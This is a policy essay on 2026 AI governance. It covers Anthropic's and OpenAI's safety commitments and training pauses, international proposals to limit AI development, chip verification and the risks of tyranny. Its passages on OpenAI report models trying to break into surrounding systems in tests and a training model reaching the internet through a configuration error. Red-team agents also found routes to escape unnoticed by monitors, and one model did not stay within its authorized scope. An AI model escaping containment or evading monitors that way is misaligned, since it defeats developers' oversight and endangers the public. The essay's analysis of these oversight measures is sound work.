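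Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy led it to develop stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons, which it activated in May 2025. Anthropic also applied precautions even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. But those protections were manageable, and Anthropic dropped the pledge before it reached the levels where compliance would have been most burdensome. Many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word, and some conclude that such commitments are worthless, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That conclusion goes too far, given the protections the policy produced.

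OpenAI's main if–then commitments are in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule this out for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. OpenAI later admitted that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

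On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release, which began two days later. The evidence for this decision was substantial. In simulated tests without production safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Other protections had to stop the requests Astra did not refuse. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

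The threshold therefore led to real precautions, but the company that wanted to sell the model also decided when they were adequate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the rule itself, the Preparedness Framework, at the same time. A commitment is much weaker if a company can rewrite it just as it begins to apply, although OpenAI said it wanted broader protections and the new version may well be stricter.

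The August restart also proved premature in at least one respect. Twenty-three days after OpenAI resumed its largest run, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But when OpenAI then had its own agents attack the research environment, the agents found more weaknesses that let them escape and reach the internet.

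OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's conclusion that its agents had no easy way to get online without its monitors noticing, which is a lower standard than finding no way at all. The public learned of the restart only on October 23. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile reported other flaws in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the repairs.

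OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a release it had planned for October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. A model now has to pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

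Anthropic's training delay, announced on November 30, was unusual because no incident forced it. Amodei said the company would use the six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published by thezvi, objects that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risk acceptable but doesn't argue for it. If he is wrong, a better-run training programme six weeks later could still be far too dangerous.

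### Do limits loosen when they become costly?

Both companies accepted delays that probably cost them money, so they did not always put speed first. But most of the delays lasted only weeks, and the companies could end any of them when they chose. By contrast, the pledge that Anthropic withdrew could have stopped the company for an unknown period while its rivals continued.

Two companies in one year are a small sample, and their restraint may have partly served their own interests. OpenAI had a reputation to repair after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay, which suggests that the delay didn't alarm investors, though it doesn't prove that they liked it. Companies may find it harder to pause when investors object or when a rival is about to overtake them.

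Legislators have loosened limits before they took effect, as New York did when it dropped the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky models. A legislature that wants a limit to last could make it harder to weaken than to pass, for example by requiring an independent estimate of how much any proposed change would add to extinction risk.

### Have the incidents led to binding rules?

By early December 2026, the incidents had produced few new obligations for AI developers. The European Union, California and New York had all passed their main AI laws before the summer's break-ins. The White House responded with a voluntary accord and a task force that has until February to make recommendations. California's new laws on auditors don't require developers to hire an auditor.

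Five months is a short time for legislation. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC took seven years to adopt its safety goals. But if the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double 21 times in seven years. The incidents have at least changed what AI companies ask for. Amodei now wants mandatory testing and officials with the power to block a release. OpenAI wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses an agreed capability limit, although, as InfoCom notes, OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce this.

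An if–then law could have spared governments from designing a response after the fact. For example, Congress could have decided in 2025 that if an AI system broke out of a test and into another organization's network, its developer must stop training comparable models until an outside investigator approved a restart. Under that law, OpenAI could not have decided on its own to resume its largest training run on August 28.

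## International limits on the pace of development

A law that halts training in one country does not bind developers in another. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing to stop anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A national limit may therefore only delay dangerous AI, and a government that expects this has less reason to adopt one.

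### Why states race

Suppose that each of two states can hold back AI development or race. A catastrophe would destroy both, whoever caused it, so it has a value of zero. If both hold back, each gets a future worth 0.8 with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, or 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784 on average. A state that races while the other holds back wins a future worth 1. If r is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, racing pays when

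1 − r > 0.784,

which is true until r exceeds about 22 per cent.

We assume that if both states race, each has an even chance of winning and the loser's future is worth 0.2. The table gives each choice's average value to one state.

| Chance of catastrophe from racing | This state's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 10% | Race | 0.90 | 0.54 |
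| 30% | Hold back | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 30% | Race | 0.70 | 0.42 |

At 10 per cent, racing is better for each state whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 0.54 each, although each would get 0.78 if both held back. At 30 per cent, each state does best by copying the other. Joint restraint can then last, but only if each state thinks the chance that the other is secretly racing is below about 23 per cent.

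Governments act on their own estimates of the risk. If racing carries a 30 per cent risk but leaders think it is 10 per cent, they will race. Even leaders who put the risk at 20 per cent, the top of the range used earlier to compare policies, would narrowly prefer racing.

Verification, or checking that other parties are keeping an agreement, can change this. Suppose a state caught cheating gets a payoff of 0.5, because the others impose sanctions and shut its project down. If racing carries a 10 per cent risk, a 29 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating worse than complying. Leaders who put the risk at only 2 per cent would need to face a 41 per cent chance. Inspections therefore have to be better at detecting cheating when leaders are less afraid of AI.

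Real states can also cheat a little. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's proposal, described below, one participant argues that each side can always gain by building AI slightly more powerful than agreed, even if fear has led both to set a low limit. Another replies that countries sometimes keep agreements even when they would gain by breaking them. Inspectors would have to catch small violations either way.

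### Three proposals

Scher and colleagues propose halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a slower, jointly supervised advance that it calls Plan A. Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which development continues unless auditors find the risk unacceptable.

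| | Halt | Plan A | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ operations | A ceiling on capabilities that rises over time | Audits above a computing threshold |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Mainly the United States and China, by bargaining | A network of AI safety institutes |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Loss of data centres on both sides | Each state stops its own developers |
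| End | Proven alignment methods and other safeguards | Handover to trustworthy AI, around 2040 | None stated |

### A halt until the science is ready

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and believe that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Their limit of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. It is also less than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. They chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

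People could keep using existing models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to retrain one. For new training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, developers would submit their code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written permission. Smaller runs would need no approval, and officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

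The agreement also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think a ban is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

The United States and China would form an executive council, which could admit other members. Each member could veto decisions, including changes to the rules, so a deadlock would leave the limits in place. The head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

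Members would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. If a state or group pursued superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. That wording seems to allow sabotage or force, which could start a war.

The halt has no end date. Conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, wide agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan means giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, and that it may expose secrets to inspectors. They also accept that no government is ready to adopt it, so they suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building steps.

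### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, presents Plan A as a story about what governments should do. In the story, American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily stop all new training while they negotiate. The governments then let companies resume training under "total research transparency". Companies publish their methods and let outsiders use their models, so that anyone can object to a dangerous technique and governments can agree to ban it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that companies would share "everything but the model weights". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who had them could remove its safeguards.

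Both countries raise the limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, confine it to secure data centres and use it to work on alignment. Once they are confident that AI is fully aligned, around 2040, they give it control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected and other human leaders continue to make everyday policy.

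The AI Futures Project does not recommend a full stop in Plan A because it expects any treaty to decay. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, a contributor, notes that the American–Russian START nuclear treaties lasted about three decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed after ten years with little progress on safety, the race would resume, perhaps in worse conditions. The AI Futures Project would prefer a full stop if it thought the agreement would last and that more capable AI would help little with safety research. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that Plan A would work as written. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, though the attempt might produce evidence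 that persuades leaders to stop.

To deter cheating, China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them. If the deal failed, each country would move to seize the other's data centres, and the owner would destroy them first. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

A critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The critic adds that a country less dependent on AI might trigger the destruction to gain an economic advantage. Experts might also disagree about whether an AI project had become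 dangerous, whereas early warning radar can show that missiles are in the air. One of the plan's authors replies that bargaining over published research would still be better than the present race, and invites better procedures. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because governments will want to know how a dispute ends before they put their economies at risk.

According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the team behind the plan gives it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. If the risk under joint restraint in the race example were 15 per cent instead of 2, restraint would be worth only 0.68, and racing would be the better choice until its risk exceeded 32 per cent.

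### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose that AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, set a computing threshold and revise it as methods improve. Earlier proposals put such thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. Above the threshold, public auditors would test a model at intervals during training, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure development paused. The institutes could also demand a safety case showing that risks were below a stated level.

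Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing those customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. It could start sooner than the other designs because much of it extends existing practices.

The plan's weakness is that each government would have to enforce a pause against its own companies. The American testing centre has already lost its freedom to publish, and an institute under political pressure might approve a model that a rival country's institute would reject. Scholefield and colleagues suggest independent international inspectors, who would help expose such approvals but could not order a government to act.

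None of the three designs states a maximum probability of extinction. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent probability unacceptable but don't say what would be acceptable, and Plan A's ceiling applies to capabilities. The conditional treaty comes closest to deliberate governance because the institutes could require developers to meet a numerical risk threshold, but it doesn't require the institutes to set one or to add up the risks from all models.

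### Counting and inspecting chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many things inspectors might verify, from the size of a training run to the results of safety tests. The proposals focus on computing because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the main nuclear treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

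Their agreement would work in four steps.

1. Find the chips. Governments combine manufacturers' sales records with customs data, electricity use, satellite images, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers.
2. Register them. Within 120 days, each state lists the location, type and quantity of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and updates the list every 90 days.
3. Gather them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility. Owners give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors witness the destruction of old ones.
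4. Check their use. Inspectors establish whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, because devices built into chips to report their use are not yet reliable enough. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible monitoring method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally hardware in the chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the necessary monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that checking only the total number of operations, or the share of computing used for training, may not be enough.

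The limit of 16 chips is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. One hundred such groups working together could do 10²⁴ in a week, so the agreement counts linked chips as one group even if they are in different buildings.

Hidden chips are a bigger problem. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, but the danger depends on how many they miss, not on the percentage. A secret project with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under six hours. Reaching superintelligence would take much longer, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the owner of the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

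Some participants in the discussion of Plan A would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. One argues that if the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo considers this a serious alternative, but he points out that a hidden stock of chips would be more valuable if nobody else had any.

### How better algorithms weaken the limits

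Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁴ in a little over four years. In about eight and a half years it would take fewer than 10²², few enough that the agreement would let anyone train it without permission.

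Inspectors could lower the thresholds to keep up, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. A threshold of sixteen chips would fall to about five after one year and two after two years, and after three years a single H100 would be too powerful to leave unmonitored. Eventually inspectors would need to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and do not consider morally desirable. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven on its own.

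This is why the halt has to cover research as well as chips. Plan A does nearly the opposite by requiring companies to publish their research so that others can spot dangerous advances. Publication also reduces the profit from a discovery, since competitors can copy it, but it spreads the discovery to any secret project. One reader of the plan would restrict dangerous knowledge to researchers with security clearances. Kokotajlo replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. He is right about that drawback, but if one published method could make a small computer dangerous, public scrutiny would come too late. The conditional treaty relies on its institutes to revise the computing threshold, but a revision would also come too late once the relevant computers are too small to track.

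### Nuclear and chemical inspections

Inspectors already do similar work for nuclear and chemical weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states without nuclear weapons declare the amount and location of their nuclear material. International inspectors then measure the material, compare buildings with their plans and monitor the sites, covering more than 700 declared facilities. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection at a site the suspected state may not have chosen to show.

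Inspectors can count AI chips, as they can nuclear material, and chips have many harmless uses, as chemical plants do. But a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied over the internet, so it can leave a data centre even if every chip stays there. An AI agreement would also need to work more reliably than the nuclear treaty has. That treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. Humanity has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think one uncontrolled superintelligence could be enough to cause human extinction.

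### The politics of 2026

A 2026 letter took its title from the idea of "pacing the frontier", and Amodei gave his September essay a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry and support global cooperation. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, and did so, but the other two steps depend on rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). By the end of November Amodei was also asking for mandatory waiting periods, but an American law requiring them would not bind a Chinese developer.

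Twenty-two political leaders joined the demand for restraint by issuing a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The call does not oblige anyone to stop development, and it creates no inspectors. The countries whose companies lead in AI would still have to agree to limits.

After President Trump met President Xi, the American government announced on September 25 an AI incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports. Scher and colleagues would begin with modest steps of this kind. An incident channel could stop each side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not limit what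 either side may build.

Trump has refused to go further. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in late September that he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. In the race example, a leader who considers the risk of extinction a hoax, as Trump has called it, will race unless the chance of getting caught exceeds about 40 per cent. As of early December 2026, no treaty limited the size or capability of AI models.

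Convincing the president would not be enough. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that American data centres are privately owned, that their owners could go to court, that Congress controls spending and that treaties need the Senate's consent. China might also refuse a deal. Plan A assumes that China would accept one because it was falling behind, but one critic puts the American lead at only about eight months and notes that China leads in robots, batteries and electricity. The plan's author answers that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That helps only if American leaders notice China's progress in time and fear AI as well as China.

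### Tyranny and monopoly

The gravest objection to these designs is that a body able to stop AI everywhere could rule everyone. The argument has five premises.

1. To enforce a worldwide limit, the body must know where nearly all powerful chips are and what people are doing with them.
2. If business, research and politics come to depend on AI, this means access to most people's plans and communications.
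3. Whoever can shut down a data centre can punish opponents, favour allies or keep the best AI for itself.
4. Victims of a tyranny can often flee abroad or get help from there, but a worldwide agreement is designed to leave no place outside it.
5. People with such powers tend to keep them and extend them.

If all five are true, a limit meant to prevent extinction could produce a permanent tyranny or monopoly, which would be an existential catastrophe even though people would survive.

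Plan A gives the surveillance premise some support. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, inspectors could read the data passing through AI chips, and the plan eventually reserves full privacy for the equivalent of 100,000 H100s out of about 100 billion, or one in a million. The author who replied says the plan would still work with a much larger private share. Another participant argues that the governments running the plan would always prefer a version without privacy protections. Cremer and Kemp raise a similar concern about emergency powers.

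In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. If physicists had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, a few people among billions would have used one, and ordinary policing could not have prevented every attack. Nobody can reliably undo an invention, so survival would depend on much stronger preventive policing, global governance or both. Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he does not claim to know that it contains one. He also recognizes that the powers needed to deal with such a technology could serve a tyrant.

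His argument justifies worldwide control of AI only if superintelligence is a technology of this kind. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the plan implausible because he does not think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If Lee is right, governments would create dangerous powers to prevent something that would not have happened anyway. Even if he is wrong, the argument justifies only as much surveillance as the danger requires. As long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, inspectors can monitor data centres without monitoring homes.

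The designs offer different safeguards:

- The halt gives the United States and China a veto over each other, limits the technical body's head to two four-year terms, and forbids inspectors to take data from a training site.
- Plan A spreads advanced AI among more companies and countries, and publishes how developers train it, which makes hidden loyalties harder to build in.
- The conditional treaty leaves enforcement to separate states and gives no exemption to an international laboratory. Some other proposals would let one joint laboratory build what everyone else may not, which is much closer to a monopoly.

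These safeguards weaken the premise that no outside power would remain. As long as the two largest powers distrust each other, neither can easily use the inspectors to conquer the other. But their rivalry does less to protect their own citizens or the rest of the world. Both governments could agree to read everyone's messages, and under the proposed halt most countries would have no vote on the council. National courts, published inspection reports and council seats for countries without AI companies would protect both groups more directly.

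Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for liberty, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. The fair comparison is therefore between the risk of tyranny with an agreement and the risk without one. If permanent tyranny were as bad as extinction, an agreement that cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 2 would be worth having if it raised the risk of tyranny from 5 per cent to 10, but not if it raised it to 15. Nobody can estimate these figures well, but a smaller reduction in extinction risk would justify an agreement that involves collecting less information and gives citizens more ways to challenge it.

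If algorithms keep improving, inspectors will have to watch ever smaller computers, so an agreement that begins by monitoring a few hundred data centres could end up monitoring private homes. Requiring members to renew the agreement every few years would give them a chance to refuse wider surveillance, but any member could also use a renewal to leave and restart the race.
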